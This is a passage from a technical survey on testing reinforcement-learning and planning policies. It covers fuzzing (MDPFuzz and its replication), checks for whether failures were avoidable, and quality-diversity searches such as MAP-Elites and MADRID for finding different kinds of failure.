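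The code also measured familiarity differently from the paper. It capped every ratio in the likelihood formula at 1, so the score could only fall as a run got longer. With a ratio of 0.95 at every step, a run of 100 steps would score 0.006 and count as unfamiliar, even if each step was ordinary. The code also updated the mixtures with only the first state and a tenth of the state pairs. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about this, the original researchers said it was a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

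The reward-only version was missing for every environment except BipedalWalker, where the program still calculated each run's familiarity and then ignored the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison did this in every environment. If so, the reward-only version spent much of its 12 hours on calculations it didn't need.

They removed these calculations, corrected the faults and ran each search three times. The reward-only version now found more crashes in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi, and the full version was ahead only in CARLA. In the first three, the reward-only version needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12. It was also ahead at equal numbers of tests, so its lead was not due to speed alone.

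In Coop Navi, the full version did better only when the fault in the stored seeds was left in place. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the original evaluation probably had the same fault.

### The new implementation

For the second stage, Mazouni and Gotlieb followed the published algorithm exactly and added random testing and three environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Taxi (carrying a passenger across a grid). Each method ran 5,000 tests, so the time spent measuring familiarity could not affect the number of crashes. They repeated every search five times, or three for CARLA.

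Both versions of the fuzzer found more failures than random testing in six of the seven environments. The reward-only version found at least as many failures as the full version in every environment, with 175% more in ACAS Xu, 33% more in CARLA, and similar numbers in the other five. Measuring familiarity more than doubled the total running time in every environment except CARLA, where the simulator is slow.

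The two stages disagree only on CARLA. The first stage used the original code, with its limited ratios and sparse updates, while the second used the paper's formula, so they tested different measures of familiarity. Chance may also explain part of the reversal, since each method had only three runs.

Both versions of the fuzzer outperformed random testing except on Lunar Lander, where all three methods performed equally. When Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced starting states there, they found an overall failure rate of about 0.5%, with the failures clustered and a dense region in one corner. Neither version of the fuzzer had exploited these clusters. The equal performance had led Mazouni and Gotlieb to expect evenly spread failures, which would have given a guided search no pattern to follow.

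Tuning the settings did little to improve the familiarity measure. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave similar results because most likelihoods were either close to zero or extremely large, as expected when multiplying so many ratios. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the update weight. Smaller values sometimes helped slightly, but no combination was best in all environments.

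They recommend dropping the familiarity measure and using the simpler fuzzer, but note that their results may not apply to other kinds of coverage guidance. Lin and colleagues later cited the study as confirming that the mixture models are effective but slow, which is nearly the opposite of its conclusion.

The replicability study also affects how to interpret MDPFuzz's later successes. In the 2026 comparison by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes in BipedalWalker, compared with 8,026 for random testing. But because of the replicability study, they used an "updated version" of MDPFuzz. It completed 81% as many tests as random testing in the same time, which would hardly be possible if it had fitted mixture models to every run. This version probably relied on reward and sensitivity alone, so its success is evidence that those two signals are useful.

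In MountainCar, it found only slightly more crashes than random testing (5,861 compared with 5,731). In CARLA, it found almost twice as many on average (291 compared with 157), but its results varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of more than half the average.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Like the count of new states in the Mario search, the likelihood of a run doesn't measure how close the run came to a crash. A slow drive along an empty road can be unfamiliar but harmless, and a car that misjudges an ordinary junction may pass through familiar states until the last half-second before it crashes. Neuron measurements by Pang and colleagues suggest that crash sequences produce unusual activity inside the network, but MDPFuzz scores only the states of the environment.

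Keeping harmless unfamiliar runs also takes tests away from more promising seeds. Suppose MDPFuzz has kept 100 mutants because their reward fell and 400 because they were unfamiliar. If both groups have the same average sensitivity, 80% of the mutations of these 500 seeds will start from unfamiliar ones. Those mutations are worthwhile if they lead to failures that the reward signal would miss, but in most of Mazouni and Gotlieb's experiments they evidently did not.

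Looking for unfamiliar runs makes most sense when the reward doesn't guide the search, as in Cart Pole. Even there, the mixture models performed poorly when Lin and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure in well-trained agents. The table gives averages over 20 searches and includes two newer methods, CureFuzz and PRT, which look for novelty in other ways.

| Environment | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Random testing | PRT |
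|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2,341 | 2,183 | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 616 | 614 | 533 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 96 | 1,502 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,261 | 525 |

In Cart Pole, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. It did best in Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the region of failures and lead the search towards it. The humanoid result comes from a version without the familiarity measure, because analysing a single test took about 553 seconds. At that rate, preparing the 2,000 seeds would have taken almost 13 days.

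The 96 tests in Mountain Car do not include those run to prepare the seeds, which were 2,000 starts that the agent had passed. The agent failed 56 of 100,000 random tests, so running 2,000 random starts would have about a 67% chance of revealing a failure before the search began. MDPFuzz could still help a tester who already has a large set of passed tests, but its advantage would be much smaller for one who starts from nothing.

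### Other ways to measure novelty

CureFuzz, the tool by He and colleagues, replaces the mixture models with two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output for any state is arbitrary but fixed. The second learns to imitate the first on the states that the search visits. For a state s, the novelty score is

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²,

where T(s) and P(s) are the outputs of the fixed and the learning network. The learning network gets plenty of practice on common states, so its error there is small. On an unusual state it has had little practice, and the error is usually larger.

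CureFuzz scores the novelty of a run as the average error over its states. Because it averages the errors instead of multiplying them, long runs don't push the score towards zero or infinity. The amount of computation also grows only in proportion to the complexity of the environment. But like a likelihood, the error measures only how unusual a state is, so CureFuzz combines it with an estimate of how likely each seed is to lead to a crash.

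The comparison by Kang and colleagues is weak evidence on whether this signal works better. In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of five searches that began with 1,000 seeds. It may have retired every seed after one crash, which would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that it discards seeds aggressively and finishes early. In that case, the rule for discarding seeds determined the total, regardless of how good the novelty score was.

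PRT, the method by Lin and colleagues, spreads out the starting states without looking at the policy's behaviour. For each new test, it takes one setting at a time, such as the cart's position or speed, finds the widest gap between the values it has already tried, and picks a value in that gap. The tester also indicates where the task should be hardest, such as near the edge of the cart's permitted range, and PRT tries starts in that region first.

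PRT needed fewer tests than random testing in all four environments, and fewer than MDPFuzz in all but Mountain Car. On the humanoid, its advantage over CureFuzz was not statistically significant. The tester's hint probably accounts for much of PRT's success in Cart Pole, where the failures lay near the edge of the range. In Mountain Car, the hint pointed to the middle of the range and the failures were some distance away, but PRT needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing.

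## Checking whether a failure could have been avoided

A search for low rewards can end at starting states from which no policy could succeed. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, and a barrier blocks the whole road ahead. A policy can avoid a crash if the car starts 40 metres from the barrier, but not if it starts 15 metres away. Closer starts tend to earn less reward, so a search that keeps reward-lowering mutants, as MDPFuzz does, may move from the first start to the second unless something rules the second out. The oracle records a crash from either start as a failure, even though only the crash from 40 metres could have been avoided.

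Most work on this problem comes from automated planning. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, define a bug by comparison with the best possible policy. A state s is a bug in policy π if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0,

where V^π(s) is the value that π achieves from s, and V*(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve from there. For a safety test, the value can be 1 if the run avoids failure and 0 if it doesn't. A policy that crashes from 40 metres gets 0 where 1 was possible, so that start is a bug. At 15 metres both values are 0, and the crash is a failure but not a bug. If the value measures travel time instead, a policy can have a bug without failing at all, for example by taking 60 seconds over a trip that needs only 50.

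### Random walks towards likely bugs

Steinmetz and colleagues search for bugs by growing a pool of test states, which at first contains only the task's initial state. Their program repeatedly picks a state from the pool, takes one to five further actions, and adds the state it reaches. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it doesn't combine states or replace one generation with another. Every test state is reachable because the program gets there from the initial state using only legal actions.

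A bias function steers these random walks by giving each possible action a weight. In the 2022 experiments, the weight was the number of steps the policy would need to reach the goal after that action. If the policy would need 30 steps after one action and 10 after another, the program is three times as likely to take the first.

The tests covered neural policies for ten planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The bias raised the share of test states with an avoidable failure from 17% to 86% in the Satellite domain and from 9% to 64% in Blocksworld. The agent can undo every action in these two domains, so every failure there is avoidable.

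Steinmetz and colleagues wrote a program to determine which states had a solution in Matching Blocksworld, a domain with dead ends. Among the states where the policy failed, the share that had a solution fell from 6% to about 1% when the bias was switched on. In Floortile, which also has dead ends, the share was about 5%. A tester who only counted failures in these domains would have blamed the policy for hundreds of states that had no solution.

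### Confirming a bug

Such solvability programs exist only for some domains. In general, deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding the best plan, and testers usually have a learned policy because planning was too slow.

Estimates of the best possible result don't show that a policy could have done better. Suppose the policy reaches the goal in 12 steps, and a calculation shows that no plan can take fewer than 8. The best plan might still take 12, so confirming a bug requires a plan of 11 steps or fewer, or a proof that one exists. Steinmetz and colleagues also proved that comparing the bounds at two different states confirms no additional bugs, since any bug confirmed that way could have been confirmed from the test state's own upper bound.

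One check uses only the policy itself. It tries every sequence of two actions from the test state and then lets the policy continue. If any of these runs does better than the policy did alone, the state is a bug. This check confirmed 98% of the avoidable failures in Transport, but only 20% in VisitAll, where the agent must visit cells of a grid. The time limits were five hours to build each pool and ten hours to check it.

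### Three more bias functions

A long run may just mean that the goal is far away. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, therefore looked at the shape of the run. Each of their three bias functions compares pairs of states along it, an earlier state A and a later state B, and uses the largest value it finds:

- Loopiness = cost of the run from A to B − estimated cost of returning from B to A
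- Detour = cost of the run from A to B − estimated cost of the best route from A to B
- Surface = cost of the run from A to B − estimated reduction in distance to the goal

Suppose a robot takes 12 steps from A to B, although the shortest path is 2 steps in either direction. Loopiness and detour are both 10. If A is 9 steps from the goal and B is 8, the robot has got only 1 step closer, so surface is 12 − 1 = 11.

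The table shows the percentage of test states confirmed as bugs in six of the 18 combinations of policy type and domain. ASNets and GNNs are two kinds of neural network.

| Policy and domain | No bias | Cost of run | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNets, Beluga (aircraft parts) | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| ASNets, Woodworking | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
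| ASNets, Blocksworld | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| ASNets, Floortile | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| GNNs, Delivery | 18.2 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| GNNs, VisitAll | 41.3 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |

At least one new bias beat both older options in 8 of 12 domains for ASNets and 4 of 6 for GNNs, though often only slightly. When distances are exact, any solvable state with a positive detour or surface value is a bug. But using exact distances instead of estimates, where feasible, did not generally help much. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further bias functions would do much better.

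For the ASNets, unbiased walks did best in Floortile and Matching Blocksworld, the two domains where dead ends were common in 2022. With any bias that runs the policy, the program always prefers a successor state from which the policy fails. This probably leads the walks into dead ends, much as searching for low reward leads to starts from which failure is unavoidable.

### Making the situation easier

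*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to confirm some bugs without a planner. If a policy passes a test but fails an easier version of it, the failure was avoidable, because some policy must be able to pass the easier version too.

One test environment is a two-lane highway. Suppose the agent is in the right lane behind a slow car, and another car is ahead on the left. The agent slows down, stays in its lane and reaches the end of the road. The tester then removes the car on the left and runs the same policy again. This time the agent moves left, into the path of a fast car, and crashes. Slowing down would still have avoided the crash, so the second starting state is a bug.

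This argument assumes that removing a car doesn't affect the others. That holds in Highway, where the other cars keep to their lanes and drive at constant speed. If the other drivers reacted to traffic, removing a car might let a faster one behind it reach the agent sooner. Random events also have to stay the same. If the simulator draws a random number for each car in turn, removing a car could shift all later draws and make new cars appear at different times.

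Formally, for every policy that works from the original state, some policy, not necessarily the same one, must work from the easier state under the same random events. In Lunar Lander, Eniser and colleagues made the task easier by lowering the ground. Repeating the original actions might then cause a crash, because the craft would stop braking at the old ground height and fall the rest of the way. A pilot could presumably slow down as before and then descend gently, but the tester has to argue this from the physics.

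### What chance does to the verdict

The crash on the highway might also have been bad luck. Suppose that after the left-hand car is gone, moving left leads to a crash in 10% of runs and slowing down leads to one in 30%, so moving left is the better choice. If the tester fixes the random events, and they happen to include a fast car on the left, the policy crashes where slowing down would have succeeded. Eniser and colleagues call this a seed-bug, after the seed that fixes the simulator's random draws. In an environment with random events, a seed-bug need not be a bug, because the policy may still have chosen the action less likely to cause a crash.

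The stricter test compares failure probabilities, which Eniser and colleagues estimated by running the policy 50 times from each state. It tries up to 500 harder versions of the test state to find one where the policy fails less often. This many comparisons can cause false alarms. If the policy fails 5 of 50 runs from the test state and has a 20% chance of failing from each harder one, about 2% of the harder states, or about nine of 500, will still show four failures or fewer. Running the policy again from the state that triggered the alarm would remove most of these errors.

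In Highway, where the researchers could compute the right answers, the relaxation test identified an average of 553 bugs, compared with 589 for the exact method. With a single seed per state, it found 71 of the 80 seed-bugs. There were far fewer seed-bugs because a policy that passes under one seed can still fail too often under others.

Exact answers about which failures were avoidable weren't available for Lunar Lander, but a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. The relaxation test found about 59 seed-bugs in Lunar Lander, and 98% of them also counted as bugs when the researchers compared failure probabilities for the same pair of states. In BipedalWalker, where smoother ground made the task easier, the test found about 13 seed-bugs.

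*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from failures to rewards. The policy is run N times from each of the two states, and a bug is reported only if the easier state earns less in every pair of runs. If the policy does equally well from both states, the chance of a false report is at most 1 in 2^N, or about 3% for N = 5. The rule also misses real bugs. If the easier state earns less in 90% of pairs, the rule would detect the bug only about 35% of the time with N = 10. Using the reported bugs as extra starting states during training clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six environments, reduced it slightly in two, and gave mixed results in the other two.

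Someone still has to know what makes a task easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automates this step for classical planning, where actions have no random outcomes. Suppose an earlier test found a plan from state s with a cost of at most 5, and an analysis of the task's rules proves that solving the task from state t costs at least 2 less. Then t has a plan with a cost of at most 3, so the policy has a bug at t if its own cost from there is higher than 3. The analysis needs the task's rules in a form that a planner can read.

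### Finding the decision that caused the failure

Confirming that a state is a bug doesn't show which decision was wrong. If a car turns a corner correctly and accelerates into a wall 27 steps later, the state at the corner is also a bug, because a better policy could have avoided the crash from there. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the harmful decision.

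A state counts as safe if some policy can avoid failure from it whatever random outcomes occur. A fault is a decision in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one, such as taking the fatal action at one of the Mario boundary states. To find faults, the program starts from the end of a failed run and works backwards, checking whether each state was safe.

For the policy that always steps right on the strip, cells 0, 1 and 2 are all bugs, but the only fault is the step from cell 2 into the first pit. The program can confirm almost immediately that cell 2 is safe, because the agent could wait there forever. The definition requires only safety, so the alternative policy doesn't have to reach the goal.

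Jain and colleagues used 13 domains, including sliding-tile puzzles, trucks that must not drive past the end of a line, and control tasks such as Cart Pole. Almost all checks took a fraction of a second, although the limit was 30 minutes. The main algorithm, TarjanSafe, often found a loop in which the agent could stay safe indefinitely. It identified at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and usually just one. No search found a failed run in the blocksworld tasks, so they contributed nothing to these results.

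Jain and colleagues conclude that testing for safety can take little compute, unlike testing whether a policy achieves the lowest possible cost, but they did not run both kinds of test on the same tasks. In the 2022 experiments by Steinmetz and colleagues, exact cost checks were infeasible on most tasks, but those policies also needed at least 0.2 seconds to choose each action, which accounts for some of the testing time. The contrast is still plausible, because finding one safe loop is enough to prove a state safe, while proving a plan optimal requires ruling out every plan with a lower cost.

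Safety checks can be slow, however. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, constructed tasks on which TarjanSafe takes exponential time. It labels the states in a loop safe only after checking the whole loop, and until then it may explore a state again each time it reaches that state by another route. A task with 30 layers has only 62 states but more than a billion routes through them. Schmalz and Jain's replacement algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states and transitions. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks and far faster on safe states in a Flappy Bird game, where a bird has to keep flying between obstacles.

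The requirement of certainty is a more basic limitation. If jumps on the strip sometimes fall one cell short and the agent cannot wait, no policy is certain to cross the pits. Every cell before the second pit is then unsafe, so the program finds no faults there, even in a policy that walks straight into the first pit. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) uses the same kind of analysis to repair policies and reports that a completely safe policy exists in 12 of the 13 benchmark domains. Many real tasks have no such policy. A definition that set a maximum acceptable failure probability would suit them better, but the paper leaves that analysis to future work.

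### Testing without a model

The fault analysis needs a formal model of the environment that lists all possible outcomes of each action. The relaxation test needs only a simulator that can load a chosen state and fix the random seed, and a change known to make the task easier. Many simulators provide no formal model, and some can't restore a state from the middle of an episode.

If the simulator can repeat a starting state, the tester can run another controller from it, as DELTA does with its challenger policy. A hand-written program or a human player would also work. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses other policies saved during training, which require no extra training. If the simulator can also restore later states, the tester can go back 10, 20 or 30 steps from a crash, try a few different actions and let the original policy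 continue.

In a deterministic environment, one success by another controller proves that the failure was avoidable. With random events, the other controller may just have been lucky. If the policy fails 6 of 10 runs and the other controller fails 2 of 10, a difference this large would occur about one time in six even if both were equally good. Fixing the seed removes this luck, but a success then shows only a seed-bug, meaning a failure that was avoidable under those particular random events. This is especially true if the tester found the successful actions by retrying the same events until something worked.

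Even if every alternative fails, the failure may still have been avoidable. With five possible actions, there are almost ten million sequences of ten actions. If only one of them avoids the crash, 10,000 random attempts have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Ten other policies trained in the same way may all share the weakness that caused the first one to fail. To show that a failure was unavoidable, the tester needs an exhaustive search or a separate argument, such as a calculation showing that the car needed more than the 15 metres to the barrier to stop.

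Discarding every unresolved failure would therefore remove some of the hardest fair tests, and counting them all would blame the policy for failures that no controller could have avoided, so a tester can report a range instead. Suppose that out of 100 failures, another controller succeeds from 40 of the starting states, and stopping distances show that failure was unavoidable from another 20. Then between 40 and 80 of the failures were avoidable, and better controllers or more searching could narrow the range.

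## Searching for different kinds of failure with quality diversity

Even a long list of avoidable failures may all result from one defect, as in the Cart-Pole example of an agent that always pushes right when the pole leans right. Suppose a policy that lands a spacecraft cuts its engines as soon as one leg touches the ground. One search might find a hundred starts from which the craft comes down on a slope and tips over, and a developer could fix all of these crashes with one change. Another search might find only three crashes but give the developer more to repair, because one comes from tipping, one from descending too fast and one from drifting off the screen.

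Reward alone can't distinguish different kinds of failure. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenarios, points out that different scenarios can produce the same loss while exposing different weaknesses.

Quality diversity algorithms are evolutionary algorithms that keep the best candidate for each kind of behaviour, instead of the best candidates overall. The user defines the kinds of behaviour with a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise how the agent acted in an episode. If b(x) is the descriptor of candidate x and f(x) is its score, the algorithms search for the candidate with the best f(x) for each possible value of b(x).

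In robotics, the candidates are usually policies, and the goal might be, for example, to find many different ways of walking. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the policy fixed and uses starting configurations as the candidates. The best start for each kind of behaviour is the one from which the policy earns the lowest reward.

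### MAP-Elites on a 3-by-3 grid

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced an algorithm that divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, so that two descriptors form a grid. Each cell of the grid holds at most one candidate. As a test method, MAP-Elites works as follows:

1. Run the policy from some random starts, and put each start in the cell that matches the policy's behaviour.
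2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate the start it holds.
3. Run the policy from the mutant, and record its reward and behaviour.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the mutant there. If not, keep whichever of the two starts has the lower reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

For the spacecraft, the descriptors could be where it first touches the ground and how fast it is descending at that moment. After the random starts, the grid might contain these rewards:

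| Descent | Left of the pad | On the pad | Right of the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 140 (pass) | 250 (pass) | empty |
| Medium | −60 (crash) | 190 (pass) | 110 (pass) |
| Fast | −130 (crash) | empty | −90 (crash) |

Four mutants then arrive:

| Behaviour of the policy | Reward | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Right of the pad, slow | 160 (pass) | fills the empty cell |
| On the pad, medium | 170 (pass) | replaces the start with reward 190 |
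| Left of the pad, fast | −110 (crash) | discarded, because −130 is lower |
| Left of the pad, fast | −150 (crash) | replaces the start with reward −130 |

The first mutant enters the grid even though the policy passed easily, while the third is left out even though it caused a crash. Passing starts are worth keeping because a mutation of one may land in a cell that no crash has reached yet. The grid also limits how much of the budget goes to common behaviour. If 90 of the first 100 random starts ended in slow landings on the pad, they would still share one of the seven occupied cells, and that cell would receive only a seventh of the next mutations.

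The replacement rule uses only rewards, not the test oracle's verdict. A successful landing that wastes a lot of fuel could therefore earn less reward than a quick crash and replace that crash in the grid. A tester who wants a complete list of failures would need to log them separately.

### Novelty Search

Novelty Search scores each start by how much the resulting behaviour differs from behaviours already seen, without using reward, then mutates the most novel starts. The version Mazouni and colleagues used measures novelty as the average distance to the three nearest earlier behaviours, and archives a behaviour for later comparisons if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

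Suppose both descriptors run from 0 to 1 and the archive contains (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.8). A new run with behaviour (0.2, 0.3) is close to the first three points and has a novelty of 0.11. A run with behaviour (0.8, 0.3) has a novelty of 0.54, so its start is the better parent, whether or not the run ended in a crash. After that behaviour is added to the archive, an identical run has a novelty of 0.34.

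Mazouni and colleagues tried this method because a pass or fail result doesn't show how close a test came to failing. If reward is a poor measure of this, as in Cart Pole, a search may work almost as well without using reward.

### Three environments, 5,000 tests

The 2024 experiments used public agents for Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, and a specially trained agent for a version of Taxi with a map of 18 by 13 cells.

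| Environment | What the search varies | Behaviour descriptor | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | horizontal and vertical push at the start | horizontal position and vertical speed at first ground contact | crashing or leaving the screen |
| Bipedal Walker | types of 15 obstacles | distance and body angle, averaged over the run | body touches the ground |
| Taxi | positions of taxi and passenger, destination | number of actions before pick-up and from there to drop-off | illegal action or hitting a wall |

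Mazouni and colleagues ran each method ten times, with 5,000 tests per run. MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz used the first 1,000 tests for initialisation, while Novelty Search ran 50 rounds of 100 tests. The researchers recorded the behaviours each method produced on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, even for methods that don't use a grid to search.

The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing:

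| Environment | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method to beat random testing everywhere. Novelty Search's results varied a lot between repetitions, probably because it depends heavily on its initial population.

These figures count failing starts, but quality diversity is meant to find different kinds of failure. Mazouni and colleagues also counted the grid cells that contained at least one failure, and found a clear advantage only in Lunar Lander. There, MAP-Elites filled 189% more of these cells than random testing, and Novelty Search filled 138% more. In Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 56% more failures than random testing but did not significantly increase the number of failing behaviours, so most of the extra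 failures were evidently of kinds that random testing had also found.

### Where the failing runs ended

To check diversity without relying on the descriptor, Mazouni and colleagues also measured the average distance from each run's final state to its three nearest neighbours. In Lunar Lander, the final states of failures found by the two quality-diversity methods were up to 30% closer together than those found by random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that this is because the craft first touched down in many different places but then hit the same edge of the terrain.

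A simpler explanation is the number of failures, since points in a region get closer together as their number grows, even if they remain just as widely spread. In these experiments, the final state in Lunar Lander depends only on the horizontal and vertical push. Three times as many points on a two-dimensional surface would be roughly 40% closer to their neighbours, so a drop of 30% isn't evidence that the failures were less varied. A fair comparison would draw the same number of failures from each method before measuring distances.

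The same problem affects Taxi in the opposite direction. By the end, MDPFuzz's failures were up to 50% farther apart than those from random testing, but MDPFuzz also found 27% fewer failures.

### Changing the descriptor

For Bipedal Walker, Mazouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with four pairs of descriptors, drawn from measurements such as the force on the joints, how often both feet leave the ground, and the angle and speed of the hips. Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with the best pair, but about 20% fewer with the worst. MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair.

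MAP-Elites is probably steadier because it also uses reward, which doesn't change with the descriptor. Novelty Search relies only on the descriptor, so a tester who chooses a poor one would do better to pick starts at random. The number of failing behaviours remained similar for all methods whichever pair was used, except for MDPFuzz, which covered about 10% fewer.

### When one start leads to several behaviours

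The 2024 experiments fixed all random events, so each start led to exactly one run and belonged in one cell. This simplified the search but limited the results to failures that occur under one random seed. In Lunar Lander, for example, the shape of the ground was the same in every test.

With random gusts of wind, the same start could lead to many different landings. Suppose the craft touches down 0.5 units left of the pad's centre in six runs out of ten, and 0.75 units right of it in the other four. The average position is the centre, where the craft never landed. Filing the start by its average position would put it in the wrong cell, and filing it by a single run would make its cell depend on the gusts in that run.

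Luck also distorts the competition within a cell. If a start leads to a crash in only one run out of 20, but the search tries it once and gets the crash, the start may receive a very low reward and keep its place for the rest of the search. A start that leads to slightly milder crashes every time would never replace it.

*Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, extends the method to random environments. It uses the repeated runs to define a generic behaviour space, which requires no knowledge of the task. Such a space could be built, for example, from the share of runs that fail and how much the reward varies between runs. The start in the wind would then have a single position, determined by all ten runs.

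With ten runs per start, a budget of 5,000 runs covers only 500 starts, and the measured failure rates are still quite noisy. If the policy fails from a start 40% of the time, the observed rate will typically fall between 25% and 55%, which could put the start in any of several cells on a fine grid. Mazouni and colleagues therefore examined how the number of runs, as well as the choice of behaviour space, affects the results.

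With two quality-diversity algorithms and three environments, they found that the approach made failures more diverse without significantly reducing their number. This is a more modest conclusion than in 2024, when they reported improvements in both. They also found that the generic space can replace descriptors designed for the task. This would make the method easier to apply, but the results could be harder to interpret. For example, a developer who knows that a policy fails in 40% of runs from a given starting point can't tell from that figure whether the craft tipped over or came down too fast.

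### Searching a football pitch for regret

An agent may earn a low reward only because the start was difficult. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for starts with high regret, where regret is the gap between what the best possible policy and the tested policy would earn from the same start. Its method, MADRID, estimates this gap by running other policies for comparison, much as DELTA does with its challenger.

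They tested TiZero, a policy that had learned 11-a-side football in a simulator through 45 days of training on a large computing system. Each test sets the positions of the ball and 20 players (all but the goalkeepers) and then lasts up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match. The estimated regret of TiZero in situation θ is

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

where V(A, B) is 1 if team A scores, −1 if team B scores and 0 if neither does. The first goal ends the test. MADRID plays each pairing four times and averages the results. If the reference policy scores against TiZero in three games and the fourth is goalless, the first term is 0.75. If TiZero, playing the same side against a copy of itself, concedes once and draws three times, the second term is −0.25. The regret is then 1.0.

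MADRID's grid divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. A third dimension holds the reference policies, which are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots that come with the simulator. This makes 8,160 cells in total. A mutation moves the players and the ball slightly, and each cell keeps the situation with the highest regret.

In randomly generated situations, TiZero was slightly better than the references on average. In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero. The references scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other games ended without a goal. A version of MADRID that kept the grid but generated every new situation from scratch found situations with less regret, so mutating earlier situations helped.

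Recordings of the games revealed several distinct weaknesses:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside.
- It sometimes shot at its own goal.
- Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who moved slowly with the ball could walk past three of them.
- It shot from narrow angles instead of first moving to a better position.
- It kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance of scoring.

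The percentages are probably somewhat too high because MADRID keeps the highest estimate in each cell, and its published algorithm doesn't include the fresh replays that prevented selection bias in the fuzz-trace comparisons. If TiZero and a reference would each score half the time from some situation, with no goal otherwise, the true regret is zero, but four games per pairing would give an estimate of 0.5 or more 14% of the time.

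The references may also share some of TiZero's weaknesses, since 48 of the 51 are earlier versions of the same policy. In addition, the search can place players in arrangements that no match would produce. The offside passes and the blocking are habits that could matter in an ordinary game, but an own goal from a bizarre starting position may not.

### Larger policies that control robots

By 2026, researchers were applying quality diversity to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. These models learn largely from recorded demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but testers can search for their failures in the same way. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the instructions. In one example, a model can follow "push coke can" but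 misses the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the scene instead and tested three models on ten tasks in which a robot arm picks up and places objects. Its method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light and the colours of the table and its reflections. If a change contradicts the instruction, for example by moving "the bowl next to the plate" far from the plate, the program makes the smallest correction that makes the scene match the instruction again.

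Q-DEG runs the model four times in each scene and scores the scene by the share of runs that fail. If all four fail, the scene scores zero, because it may be impossible. This keeps the search on scenes that the model can sometimes handle, but it also excludes many hard, solvable ones. A scene in which the model succeeds 10% of the time has about a 66% chance of being excluded.

Q-DEG takes its descriptor from the activity of the model's last layer before the action output, recorded at the start of each run. It compresses these thousands of numbers to two, which define a grid of 100 by 100 cells. To encourage exploration, each cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and a scene's score is its failure rate minus its cell's threshold. After each scene with a failure rate above the threshold, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards that rate. If scenes in one cell each fail three times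 out of four, the first scores 0.75, the second 0.675 and the third about 0.61, so the search gradually gains more from finding hard scenes in a new cell than in the same one.

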